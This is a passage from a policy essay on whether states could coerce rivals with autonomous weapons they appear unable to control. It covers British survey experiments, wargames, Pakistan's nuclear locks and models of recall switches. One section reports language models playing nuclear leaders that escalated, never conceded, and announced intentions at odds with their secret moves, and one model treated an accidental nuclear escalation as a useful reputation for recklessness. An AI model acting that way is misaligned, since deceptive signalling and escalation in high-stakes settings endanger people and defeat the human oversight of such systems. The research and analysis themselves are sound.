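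The law was probably aimed at South Korea, which has openly planned to strike the North's leadership if war breaks out. Seoul kept those plans, and in October 2022 the United States repeated that the Kim regime would not survive any use of nuclear weapons. There is no good evidence that the law changed anyone's mind, but these responses don't show that it failed, since it was meant to prevent an attack on the leadership and no such attack has taken place.

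### Autonomous weapons

All four cases are nuclear, and none involved a government advertising an AI weapon as uncontrollable. Leys, like Schwartz and Horowitz, discusses the coercive uses of autonomy mainly through invented scenarios. A government may still have tried it, since one that did might prefer rumours to an announcement.

Putin's 2018 speech about the Poseidon torpedo comes nearer to such an advertisement than the older cases do. But Putin boasted of a new means of attack and did not say that Russia might be unable to stop it. Horowitz notes that people still disagree about whether the weapon exists and, if it does, how close it is to deployment. A government that has trouble convincing outsiders that it has built a torpedo will have more trouble convincing them that it cannot control the torpedo's software.

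## Whether people back down when a machine holds the decision

There is no real case to study, but researchers can invent a crisis and tell people that the machine exists, which also avoids having to prove that it does. Schwartz and Horowitz did this in three survey experiments in Britain, which are the most direct evidence so far of how people react when a machine decides whether to launch.

### An invented war in Estonia

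The scenario takes place in 2030. The war in Ukraine formally ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. In the first study, everyone began with an ambiguous threat. Putin publicly warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, but did not mention nuclear weapons.

Respondents then read a second version, in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Half learned that Putin would make the final decision. The other half learned that a computer would make it instead, and that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO attack. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that Putin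 had given the order. The second group also read that they had confirmed the automated system was switched on.

Schwartz and Horowitz asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and how likely it was to use one by mistake if NATO did not. They also asked whether Britain should join in with missiles or strike aircraft despite the threat. They consider the scenario a fair test. Britain has nuclear weapons and a treaty duty to Estonia, and Russia has made nuclear threats before without carrying them out, which should all make people less willing to yield. But Russia has also used a partly automatic launch system and accepted enormous losses in Ukraine, which should make the threat easier to believe.

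The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who answered | 800 UK adults, September 2023 | About 1,060 UK adults, February 2024 | 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No real difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Perceived chance of accidental use if NATO obeys | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |
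| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% | No significant difference | Lower: support for defiance fell by about 9 points |

In Study 1, automation made the threat more believable and more effective. It nearly doubled the share of respondents who strongly opposed defying Putin, but 42 to 47 per cent still supported defying him, depending on which threat they had read.

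In Study 2, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the statement that a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. People still thought automation made both deliberate and accidental nuclear use more likely, but its effect on their willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant. One explanation is that a machine frightens people less when they suspect somebody can stop it. The evidence for this is weak, because the effect pointed in the same direction in both studies and the difference between them may be due to chance.

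The main figures are the same in the May 2025 preprint and the version the journal *International Organization* published in January 2026. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, however, Schwartz and Horowitz report a rise of over 13 points in the public's belief that Russia would launch. That figure probably comes from Study 2, since they describe a sample of more than 1,000 people.

Part of the effect found in the preprint came simply from mentioning nuclear weapons. After the ambiguous threat in Study 1, 35 per cent of people thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat of either kind, 56 per cent thought so, and support for defiance fell from 54 to 45 per cent. A leader can therefore make a threat somewhat more credible by making it explicit, without handing the decision to a machine.

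### What the politicians did

The MPs' answers matter more than the public's because MPs are closer to the people who would decide. Each MP read every version, with the two nuclear threats in random order, so that Schwartz and Horowitz could compare each MP's answers across versions. This gets more information out of a small sample, but it also makes it easier for respondents to guess what the researchers hope to find. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that such guesses rarely change the answers.

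The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after the ambiguous threat, 38.5 per cent when Putin controlled the weapons and 39.1 per cent when a computer did. They therefore did not find the computer's threat more believable than Putin's, but they were less willing to defy it.

A fall of nine points among 117 MPs is a net change of ten or eleven MPs. If automation made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance in about 2 per cent of such surveys (in the preprint, about 1 per cent). But Schwartz and Horowitz compared the two threats on three questions, and a simple correction for this would raise the figure to 6 per cent, just above the usual cut-off of 5.

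The size of automation's effect also depends on how support is measured. Schwartz and Horowitz got the nine-point figure by reducing a seven-point scale to two groups, MPs who supported defiance and those who did not. By this measure, support was 13.3 points lower after the automated threat than after the ambiguous one, and automation accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. On the full scale, they report that automation moved the average by only 0.18 of a point, while the change from an ambiguous to an explicit human-controlled threat moved it by 0.39. Automation therefore accounted for about a third of the total change. Perhaps it mostly affected MPs who were already near the middle of the scale.

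### Why they might yield to a machine they found no more believable

Schwartz and Horowitz think the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved. An MP might put the chance of nuclear use at 39 per cent in both cases, but think the true figure is between 30 and 50 for Putin and anywhere from 5 to 90 for an unfamiliar computer. A cautious politician might back down because the chance could be as high as 90 per cent.

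Their other explanation is that the machine gave MPs an excuse to offer voters.

Only the first explanation, the MPs' uncertainty, would support the case for unpredictable weapons, because a perfectly dependable machine would serve just as well as an excuse. Researchers could test this explanation by asking MPs for a range instead of a single number. To test the second, they could tell half of the MPs that the public would never learn why Britain had held back. Those MPs would not need an excuse, so if the second explanation is right, the effect should disappear among them.

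The politicians also seem less worried than the public that the technology will fail. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have more faith in the testing a country would do before deploying such a system. If so, a government hoping to deter its rivals with erratic machines might find it harder to frighten their officials, whom it most needs to influence, than their public.

### An automatic threat, not an unpredictable one

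The main limit of these experiments is that they remove almost all the doubt that would surround an automatic threat in a real crisis. The machine has a stated trigger, and intelligence agencies have confirmed that it is on. Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to compare the two kinds of threat in a strong form, and they leave the effect of doubt to later research.

Only the accident questions deal directly with a machine that does something its owner did not intend. In Study 1, automation raised the perceived risk of an accident by 12.3 points if NATO defied the threat and by over 13 points if it obeyed. On average, then, automation did not increase the extra risk of defying rather than obeying. By the earlier calculation, only that extra risk should influence a rival, yet opposition to defiance rose.

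People in the survey may have reacted to the total danger, not just the part they could avoid by obeying. That would strengthen the case for uncontrolled weapons, because a threat could work even if obeying it brought little safety. But the people who feared accidents may not have been the ones who changed their minds, and the averages are not enough to tell. The people surveyed also didn't have to live with the risk for months after giving way, when it would have become clearer how much safety obeying had brought them.

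The MPs' answers show how much the risk if obeyed can matter. They saw a 39.1 per cent chance of nuclear use if NATO defied the automated threat and a 28.2 per cent chance of accidental use if it obeyed, so obeying removed little more than a quarter of the danger. Suppose, as before, that safe defiance is worth 10 and a disaster costs 1,000. If obeying were perfectly safe, an MP should defy the threat only if abandoning Estonia would cost more than about 385. But since obeying is also dangerous, the figure falls to

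(0.391 − 0.282) × 1,000 − (1 − 0.391) × 10 ≈ 103.

An MP who feared that NATO would collapse might well judge the loss to be that great. The calculation uses invented stakes and treats the group's average answers as one person's beliefs, but it may help explain why the average MP leaned towards defiance despite seeing a large risk of nuclear attack.

### The price of frightening people

A threat can succeed in a crisis and still leave the threatening state worse off if rivals respond by arming. In Study 1, people saw Russia as more dangerous after reading an explicit nuclear threat than they had after reading an ambiguous one. They were also more willing to increase defence spending "significantly" and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons.

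Automating the nuclear threat added no significant drawback of this kind compared with keeping it under human control. Schwartz and Horowitz suspect this is because almost any nuclear threat alarms people, leaving little room for automation to alarm them more. They note that leaders usually avoid explicit threats, so an ambiguous threat may be the more realistic alternative to an automated one. In that case, a leader who moved from vague warnings to an automated threat would provoke the full rearmament response. Rearmament would happen slowly, because new weapons take years to build, while any concessions would come during the crisis.

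Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes in attitude "meaningful but modest" and add that automation is far from guaranteeing that coercion will work. They studied only nuclear weapons, though they suggest that the results may carry over to conventional threats. A survey about a missile that could destroy a city does not show how people would react to drones that might sink a ship.

### Leaders with a reputation for madness

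Research on leaders who seem mad has a longer record than the surveys about automation and deals more directly with unpredictability. It only partly applies to autonomous weapons, because it concerns doubt about a person's choices.

In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2019) ran the first statistical test of the idea across many cases, using news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness. Such a reputation harmed general deterrence, which means discouraging rivals from starting disputes. Once a crisis had begun, it sometimes hurt and sometimes helped, depending on the conditions. McManus's analysis points to a commitment problem, in which rivals doubt that a mad leader will leave them alone after they comply, so the reputation raises the risk if obeyed as well as the risk if defied.

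According to an article on Tufts University's website, McManus's early research found that seeming mad can help leaders when the impression comes from their extreme aims, but not when it comes from their extreme tactics. It can also help leaders who seem mad about one particular situation, but not those who seem mad by nature. A leader who is irrational only about one island gives rivals a clear way to stay safe, which is to leave the island alone. Drones that stay in their hangars until a ship crosses a line would have the same advantage.

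Surveys give the strategy somewhat more support. In *Madman or Mad Genius?*, Schwartz (2023) ran five survey experiments and found that perceived madness gave leaders limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries but significantly damaged their standing at home. Other survey research, described in a business school's notice of a talk (CEIBS, *Crazy Like a Fox?*), found that perceived madness makes threats more believable but promises of peace less so, especially for leaders with a very strong reputation for madness.

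The surveys and the historical record may differ because they measure different things. A survey can describe two leaders who differ only in that one seems mad, and ask about a single crisis. Real leaders with a reputation for madness may also differ from others in many other ways, some of which provoke disputes, so the historical statistics cannot prove that madness itself caused the harm. But the record also covers the long periods between crises, when rivals have time to arm, find allies or stop trusting the leader's promises. If surveys about madness miss these effects, surveys about automated weapons probably miss them too.

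A calm government with erratic drones has one advantage over a mad leader. It can credibly promise to recall the drones, as long as it is still able to.

### Games with autonomous forces

People in a wargame can respond to each other's moves, which they cannot do in a survey. RAND ran a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, about a conventional conflict in which both people and machines made decisions. Players thought of changing their forces' level of autonomy to signal resolve, without a theorist suggesting it. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to unintended escalation.

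RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, as Leys argued about robots on tripwire duty. But allies may not see replacing crewed forces with machines as a weaker promise to defend them, as Leys feared would happen in South Korea. RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to calm things down. An autonomous weapon might therefore fail to detect that a rival was trying to obey it.

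One exploratory game cannot show how often any of this would happen. RAND's main findings describe how players used their own machines and the escalation that followed. They do not include a case of an opponent backing down because a machine was in charge. The game does suggest that the same crisis can involve both using autonomy as a signal and losing control of events.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

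Software can play many more turns than busy officials can. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Newer models have since overtaken all three. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then secretly chose their actual moves from a list that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

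Payne also built accidents into the simulation, which occasionally replaced a player's chosen action with a more violent one, as a malfunction or a disobedient officer might. Only that player knew it was an accident, so the opponent saw the action and had to guess the intention. These accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games.

Nuclear threats and attacks rarely led opponents to de-escalate. They did so after 25 per cent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, and only 18 per cent of the time when the action reached tactical nuclear use. More often they escalated in return. The few threats that worked came from players that had already shown they would follow through.

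These percentages would be stronger evidence against threats if the models had ever made a concession. The list included eight, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them in any game. Models that de-escalated only became less violent. The games are therefore a poor test of which threats win concessions.

Gemini came closest to deliberate unpredictability. Its reasoning described unpredictability as a strategy in 29 per cent of turns, compared with 14 per cent for Claude and none for GPT-5.2, and its actions matched its announcements only half the time. It won four of its 12 games against the other models, while GPT-5.2 won six and Claude eight. This is weak evidence that unpredictability loses, since a player with an even chance in each game would win four or fewer of 12 about 19 per cent of the time. Payne's instructions also described one of the two leaders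 as unpredictable, so some of this behaviour came from the assigned role.

The accidents are more relevant to lost control, but the opponent does not know about the danger they pose. In one game GPT-5.2 chose a large but limited nuclear attack in the final turns, and an accident turned it into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, so the risk of an accident had not restrained it. Some models treated their own accidents as useful. After one, GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival might now believe it was willing to "escalate unpredictably". That would give it a reputation for recklessness, whereas Schelling's argument depends on the rival believing that events are partly outside the owner's control.

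Payne thinks such simulations could become a useful tool once researchers know where the models do and do not reason like people. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame with AI players in a border dispute between two nuclear powers, and warn in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows why such players escalate. Until someone does, the games are better evidence of how these models behave than of how a human cabinet would behave.

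### An experiment on the claim itself

None of these studies presents people with a weapon that its owner visibly cannot control and lets them decide how to respond. An experiment could randomly assign each participant one of four versions of a scenario in which armed drone boats guard a disputed strait.

| Version | If the rival's ships cross the line | If they stay away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human control | A commander decides whether to attack | No attack |
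| Dependable machine | The boats always attack | No attack |
| Erratic machine that returns to port | The boats may attack, and nobody can stop them | No attack |
| Erratic machine that stays at sea | The boats may attack, and nobody can stop them | The boats may still attack |

If people yield to an erratic machine only when yielding makes them safe, boats that return to port should deter far better than those that stay at sea. If people react to the total danger, as the public in Study 1 may have done, both should deter about equally well. The comparison with human control would show whether an erratic machine deters more than an ordinary threat does.

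Researchers would also need to separate the effect of unpredictability from the effect of the size of the risk. Among people who read about erratic boats, they could tell some that the chance of attack was 20 per cent, and others that experts' estimates averaged 20 per cent but ranged from almost nothing to more than half. If the second group backed down more often, the difference would be due to uncertainty itself. Another version could replace confirmed intelligence with the owner's unsupported claim, which is closer to the evidence a real rival would have.

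The experiment should also offer more choices than defying or yielding. The target could send one ship to test the line, build up its forces, or destroy the boats before they left port. The last choice matters because a frightening weapon may provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames by the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, in which military officers, officials and academics faced a nuclear crisis. Many of those who had a way to hack the other side's nuclear command systems used it, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such a capability launched a nuclear attack. Those players were exploiting a weakness rather than reacting to an erratic machine, but a survey limited to questions about defending Estonia would miss such responses.

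To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a nine-point difference between two separate groups, researchers would need about 480 people in each, or roughly 1,900 for all four versions. That many politicians or officers would be hard to recruit (the House of Commons has only 650 members), so each person would have to read several versions or play through several crises.

Pairs of players could also compete for real money in a laboratory. One player could hand a decision to a random device that might destroy both players' winnings, and the other would see the handover before choosing whether to give way. Small sums cannot reproduce the fear of war, but players would at least lose money by making a mistake. The game should run for many rounds, and the device should sometimes go off even after the other player gives way, because a person who gives way in the first round may spend the next few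 buying the means to destroy the device.

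## Whether a state relying on this threat would refuse control methods

A state that deters rivals with an erratic weapon might seem to lose leverage if the weapon becomes more predictable. On that reasoning, it would refuse better testing, monitoring and recall, even if another government offered them free. There is no public record of a government doing this with an AI weapon, so the prediction is based on the state's incentives. The nearest real comparison is Pakistan's handling of its nuclear weapons.

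### Reasons to refuse

Suppose the state whose drone boats guard a strait fits them with an off switch, and its rival, which had thought nobody could recall the boats, finds out. As before, the dispute is worth 10 and a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000. If a ship crosses the line and the boats have a 3 per cent chance of causing a disaster, leaving them at sea means an expected loss of 30. A switch that works four times in five would cut that loss to 6. Pressing it would save the state 24 in a dispute worth only 10, so the rival will expect the state to press it. The switch again leaves the decision to a person who might reconsider, which is the problem Schelling was trying to avoid.

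Accepting a switch from the rival makes this worse. A state may be able to hide a switch it built itself, but a rival that supplied one knows that it exists, roughly how well it works and perhaps how many boats could carry it.

The state may also need the danger because it would lose an ordinary fight. Without the shared risk, the stronger army has its advantage back. Schram's model shows why a weak state might want a lot of risk. In the model, the probability that a conventional war ends in a nuclear exchange is

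n/(n + α/(w(1 − w))),

where w is the defender's chance of winning the conventional war, and n and α are again the accident rate and the speed at which the war would otherwise end. Evenly matched armies run the greatest risk because their wars last longest. With n = 0.1 and α = 1, the probability is about 2.4 per cent for an even match. It is only 0.9 per cent if the defender has one chance in ten of winning, because the fighting would soon be over. To create the same danger as an evenly matched state, the weak defender would need forces almost three times as accident-prone. Methods that prevent accidents would therefore take away something it has trouble producing in the first place.

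### Reasons to accept

A state can secretly install a switch, since outsiders cannot easily inspect its software. It also does not have to get its control methods from a rival government. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do, including on AI safety. A navy can take a testing method from a published paper without revealing anything to its rival.

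The state could even reject an offer of control methods in public and secretly build the same controls at home. It would lose almost nothing by refusing publicly, so a sensible rival would not treat the refusal as proof that the boats have no switch. But the crews who maintain the boats would know about the switch, and one of their members might reveal it.

A leader who has a recall switch may also choose not to use it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite survey experiments by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf in which Americans punished leaders who failed to carry out explicit nuclear threats, but not those who failed to carry out vague ones. A leader who had publicly promised to keep the boats at sea might be punished similarly for recalling them. With the stakes above, however, the punishment would have to exceed 24, over twice what the dispute is worth, to stop him. Public punishment would be enough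 only for a leader who had less to fear from a disaster, perhaps because he expected to lose power anyway. If he valued the harm from a disaster at 200 instead of 1,000, he would gain less than 5 by pressing the switch, and might well not press it.

The best reason for a state to accept control methods is that a state using risk as a threat has to get the amount of risk right. By the earlier calculation, a successful threat is worth 10(1 − q) − 1,000q to its owner, where q is the chance of disaster when the rival obeys. Suppose the owner has not tested its boats and thinks that q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 per cent. If the rival yields either way, launching the boats is worth about 9 at the lower risk and −9.2 at the higher, an average slightly below zero. If the owner could learn from tests which kind of boat it had, even without improving any of them, it could launch the safer ones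 and keep the others in port. The threat would then be worth about 4.5 on average.

An owner of dependable boats could also program them to attack three crossings in a hundred, chosen at random, and never to attack a ship that stayed away, whereas an owner of erratic boats has to accept whatever risk they carry. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise suggest that a belief in accidental launches might discourage governments from automating, because they fear losing control themselves.

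### Comparing the methods

A control method can reduce the risk if the rival defies the threat (p), the risk if it yields (q), or both. The table applies the earlier test to the boats. Under that test, the rival yields when (p − q)L > (1 − p)G. The gain (G) is 10 and the loss (L) is 1,000 for both sides. These figures are invented, and none of the works cited here makes this comparison.

| Method | p | q | Danger avoided by obeying, (p − q)L | Gain from defying, (1 − p)G | Does the rival yield? | Value to the owner |
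| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3% | 1% | 20 | 9.7 | Yes | −0.1 |
| Testing that prevents only attacks on ships that obey | 3% | 0.1% | 29 | 9.7 | Yes | 9.0 |
| Testing that takes 0.9 points off both risks | 2.1% | 0.1% | 20 | 9.79 | Yes | 9.0 |
| Recall switch that the rival expects to work four times in five | 0.6% | 0.2% | 4 | 9.94 | No | −6.0 |
| The same switch, kept secret | 3% in the rival's eyes, 0.6% in fact | 1% in the rival's eyes, 0.2% in fact | 20 | 9.7 | Yes | 8.0 |

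Better testing helps the owner here even if the rival knows about it. It prevents most attacks on ships that obey, which gives the rival more reason to obey and lets the owner keep nearly the whole gain. A state that refused such testing would weaken its own threat.

Testing would hurt the owner if it also made the boats much safer for ships that crossed the line. If it cut both risks by nine-tenths, p would fall to 0.3 per cent and q to 0.1 per cent, and the rival would go ahead (2 against 9.97). But an owner who understood its boats that well could program them to restore some of the danger of crossing.

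A recall switch that the rival knows about weakens deterrence the most, because the rival expects the owner to use it after a crossing. With the original boats, deterrence fails once the rival thinks the switch would stop a disaster about half the time. If testing has already cut q to 0.1 per cent, deterrence survives a switch that works almost two times in three. A state could therefore offset part of the harm from a recall switch by also accepting better testing.

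These limits apply only if the rival is sure that the owner has a switch and would use it. If the rival only suspects that there is a switch, and the switch would work four times in five, it still yields unless it thinks the switch is more than about 63 per cent likely to exist. The threat could therefore still work despite rumours of a switch, but the rival's own records of having supplied it would probably raise its estimate above that level.

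Suppose instead that the rival knows about the switch and is certain that the owner will press it if the ships turn back, but is unsure whether the owner will press it if they cross. Then q falls to 0.2 per cent, and the threat works if the rival puts the chance of the owner pressing the switch after a crossing below 75 per cent. A desperate leader might keep the rival's estimate that low, but most governments could not, given how much they would save by pressing the switch.

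Larger stakes change the result. If each side would lose 10,000 in a disaster, the rival would yield even with a visible switch on the boats, because obeying would still reduce its expected loss by 40. But the remaining 0.2 per cent risk would give the owner an expected loss of 20, twice what it stood to win, so the owner would want more control than the switch provided.

### Which states would refuse

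A state with strong conventional forces has little reason to refuse either kind of method. It benefits from less shared risk and can show its resolve in other ways. Schram finds that when states are unsure of each other's resolve, signalling it with conventional forces can lead to fewer conflicts and less nuclear danger than signalling it with nuclear risk. A strong state might even press a weaker rival to adopt control methods, to remove that rival's threat.

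Whether a weaker state would refuse control methods depends largely on whether it is defending the status quo or trying to change it. A defender may have to keep up its threat for decades, so even a small q adds up, which gives it good reason to want reliable weapons. It could also keep a recall switch in quiet years and disable it in a crisis. A state that wants its rival to give something up needs a larger p, because the rival would lose something by retreating, and a visible switch would weaken its threat more. It may need the danger to last only a few weeks, so it can also tolerate worse accidents.

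It is not always clear whether a state is defending the status quo or revising it. In Schwartz and Horowitz's hypothetical war over Estonia, Russia's threat to NATO is formally a deterrent, but it protects Russia's own conquest.

A state that doubts it could retaliate after a first strike wants its weapons to work every time, so it would welcome testing. It might still reject a recall switch, because an enemy who found the switch could use it to disarm the state. More secure retaliatory forces would make automated launch less tempting "at least for defensive purposes", as Schwartz and Horowitz put it. But a state that wants to take territory may take more risks once it knows that nobody can disarm it.

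| Conventional forces | Aim | Sure that it could retaliate? | Better reliability | Visible recall switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Either | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| Strong | Either | No | Accepts | Accepts for most weapons, refuses for those it would retaliate with |
| Weak | Defending | Yes | Accepts | May accept in peacetime and refuse in a crisis |
| Weak | Changing the status quo | Yes | Probably accepts, in private | Refuses |
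| Weak | Either | No | Accepts eagerly | Refuses, mainly for fear that an enemy would use it |

Only two of these five kinds of state would refuse a switch because they wanted the rival to fear a loss of control, and one of those two might refuse only during a crisis. None of the five has much reason to refuse reliability. This sorting is based only on incentives, and a real government may fit more than one row. Pakistan, for example, has looked to its nuclear weapons both to deter an Indian invasion and to protect its gains in the Kargil War.

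### Pakistan and American help

Pakistan is the best real test of the refusal argument, because it relies on nuclear risk against a stronger India and has had offers of help in keeping its weapons under control. Khan (2019), a former Pakistani brigadier, explains in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* that Pakistan's planners faced a dilemma over how much to reveal. If they said they would use nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, India would have room for a conventional attack, but if they threatened to use them early, India might call their bluff. They chose to keep the doctrine vague and the command system hidden, and left India to work out the risk.

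Khan also describes three ways Pakistan could handle its weapons in a crisis. It could send them out fully assembled, with orders for field commanders to follow if communications failed. It could send out the parts separately and assemble them only on orders from the top, which is safer but might leave the weapons useless after a surprise attack. Or it could leave everything under peacetime control. Khan calls the last option the most stable but warns that "assuring stability erodes deterrence", which is close to the argument for refusing control methods.

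Yet Pakistan seems to have wanted locks on its weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* cites former Pakistani military officials who say the country developed its own permissive action links, which keep a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters a code. At least two people, and perhaps three, must authenticate a launch code. Khan also thinks the warheads probably have codes, though he doubts that the technology matches what the superpowers had. By these accounts, Pakistan kept control of its weapons and hid how the control worked, much as the boats' owner does with a secret switch.

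Pakistan was more careful about help from abroad. It accepted some American training and what one of its officers called rudimentary equipment, but the same officer described American access to its nuclear facilities as a red line. An official said in 2009 that Pakistan would take only "non-intrusive" measures. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Pakistanis suspected that American technology in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington disable the weapons.

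That suspicion had some basis in how Pakistan saw its position. The Congressional Research Service recounts that after the attacks of September 2001, President Pervez Musharraf reportedly moved the arsenal to at least six secret sites, while Pakistan's leaders did not know whether the United States might strike it. In 2005 Condoleezza Rice told senators that Washington was prepared to try to deal with Pakistan's weapons if there were an Islamist coup, which suggested it had a plan to secure them. A government in this position would keep American engineers away from its warheads even if it had no interest in frightening India with the risk of accidents.

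Pride may have played a part too. General Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear organisation for many years, said that a country that could make nuclear weapons and cruise missiles could surely make the locks, which are far simpler.

More recently, Pakistan chose to reduce one source of danger. Its longer-range missiles could carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so India could not have known which kind was coming. After the fighting of May 2025, Pakistan created a separate rocket force for conventional missiles. In The Week's *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026), General Anil Chauhan, then leaving his post as India's most senior officer, said that the Pakistanis "recognised that ambiguity as a mistake". The Week explains that firing the missiles during the conflict would have raised the possibility of a nuclear attack. That risk frightened Pakistan as well as India, so the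 missiles were hard to use.

Chauhan speaks for Pakistan's adversary, so his account may be biased. But Dawn reports that Kidwai, now an adviser to Pakistan's nuclear command, also said the new force would raise the nuclear threshold by adding a layer between conventional fighting and nuclear use. He insisted that Pakistan's nuclear deterrent had held throughout. Pakistan may simply have wanted more missiles that it could fire. Either way, a weaker state that depends on nuclear risk gave up some of that risk, which we would not expect if the refusal argument were right.

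### How to tell the motives apart

A government that refused control methods because it wanted its rival to fear accidents would probably not admit it. It would cite sovereignty and security, the same reasons a government afraid of hidden access would give. The terms on which each would accept help with control methods are better evidence of its motive.

A published design for a control method that a state could build itself, with no foreign parts and no inspections, would remove the fear of a kill switch and most worries about secrecy. Pride would also be less of an obstacle, because the state's own engineers would do the work. If the state could afford to build something like it and still didn't, that would be much stronger evidence that it wanted the risk.

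A state could be asked to announce that it can recall its drones, without showing how. The announcement would reveal no technical secrets and give foreigners no access, but it would undo a threat that relied on the drones being beyond recall. A state that installed a recall switch but refused to announce it would probably be protecting the threat, although it might also worry that an enemy would start looking for the switch.

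Another sign, suggested by the boats example, is that a state accepts help with reliability but not with visible recall. A state afraid of hidden access should be about equally wary of both, since a foreign testing tool could carry malicious code, as could a foreign switch. Bucknall and colleagues list this danger, along with leaks of sensitive information, among the risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety. Timing would also help distinguish the motives, because pride and fear of foreign access exist in quiet years as well as in crises. A state that removed its own recall links only when a crisis began would more likely be trying to raise the danger. But it might also be preparing for jamming, and the danger would have no effect unless the state let its rival notice the change.

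By these tests, Pakistan's home-made locks are evidence that it did not refuse control. Its silence about how they work is harder to interpret, because secrecy both keeps India uncertain and protects the weapons from attack. A state that secretly builds a switch while publicly rejecting one looks the same from outside as a state that has none. Foreign intelligence might distinguish the two at the time. Otherwise, the evidence may come decades later from archives or retired engineers, as it did with the Soviet Perimeter system.

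### Whether a rival would offer them

The possible supplier also has doubts about sharing control methods. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that sharing "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". If AI were easier to control, armed forces would use it for more tasks, including some where it was still not dependable enough and might set off a crisis. Some safety techniques also make AI systems more capable, so sharing them could strengthen a competitor.

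The United States had a similar worry about Pakistan. RAND reports that American policymakers withheld permissive action links because they feared that Pakistan, with better control over launch, would keep its weapons at higher readiness, which might have increased the overall danger. Dawn gives a different reason, that the law did not allow the transfer. Both could be true, so a supplier's refusal is as hard to interpret as a recipient's. If Pakistan did build its own locks, withholding American ones may only have delayed the higher readiness that Washington feared.

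Suppose the state that the boats threaten could supply the testing that cuts q from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If its rival launches the boats untested, the supplier gives way and still faces an expected loss of 10. If the boats are tested, it also gives way, but its expected loss falls to 1. Each government is about 9 better off with testing, so both could gain from a deal to share it, even though the threat becomes stronger.

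Sharing the testing method is risky because the rival might never have launched the untested boats, which were worth slightly less than nothing to it. In that case the supplier could have crossed the strait safely and gained 10. By sharing, it would make the boats a usable threat and lose 1 instead. If sharing makes the launch certain, the supplier should share only when it thinks its rival is more than 55 per cent likely to launch the boats untested. That is hard to judge about a foreign navy, and if the supplier waits until the boats are at sea to be sure, it may be too late to test them.

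A visible recall switch would suit the supplier much better. Against boats already at sea, it would raise the supplier's expected result from −10 to about 4, because the supplier could cross the line at fairly low risk. But it would lower the owner's result from about zero to −6. The supplier would therefore most like to provide the recall switch, which the owner has the most reason to refuse. It has to be careful about providing the method the owner would welcome.

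## Which control methods rivals could share, and what they have agreed so far

Most control methods weaken a threat less than a visible recall switch does, often because an outsider could hardly tell whether a state had adopted them. The table sorts five methods by what a rival could see. The last column is based on the earlier reasoning that a rival yields only if obeying removes enough of the danger.

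| Method | What a rival could see | Effect on a threat based on lost control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing and evaluation | The published procedure, but not how a particular weapon performed | Little, or strengthens it by making it safer to obey |
| Limits on area and duration | Where the weapons go and how long they stay out | Limits on area can strengthen it, limits on time tend to weaken it |
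| Monitoring | Almost nothing, unless the owner reports what it finds | Little, since watching a weapon does not stop it |
| Recall and shutdown | Nothing until the owner uses it | Weakens it once the rival knows about the switch |
| Verified human control | That a person makes the decision | Ends a threat of launch without orders, but not a threat about what weapons do after launch |

### Testing, limits and monitoring

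Testers run a weapon in conditions close to those of war, try to fool it, record how it fails, and repeat the tests after updates. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, summarises 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts settled on after nearly two years of unofficial talks. They include checking that a weapon can return to a safe state when something goes wrong and listing in advance the catastrophic errors it might make, and a navy could follow all 22 without its rival knowing.

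The navy could also publish its procedures, which would show the rival that it tests its boats but not how any boat performed. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) compares this to how the United States handles legal reviews of new weapons. Washington urges other countries to carry out these reviews but does not publish its own.

Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, want governments to exchange test results as well. They argue that other governments are more likely to believe a state that blames an incident on a flaw if it disclosed the flaw beforehand. A state that wanted to look dangerous could exploit this by disclosing a fault and leaving it unrepaired, which would be better evidence than a boast. But a rival would also learn how to avoid or trigger the fault, and would probably expect the owner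 to repair it.

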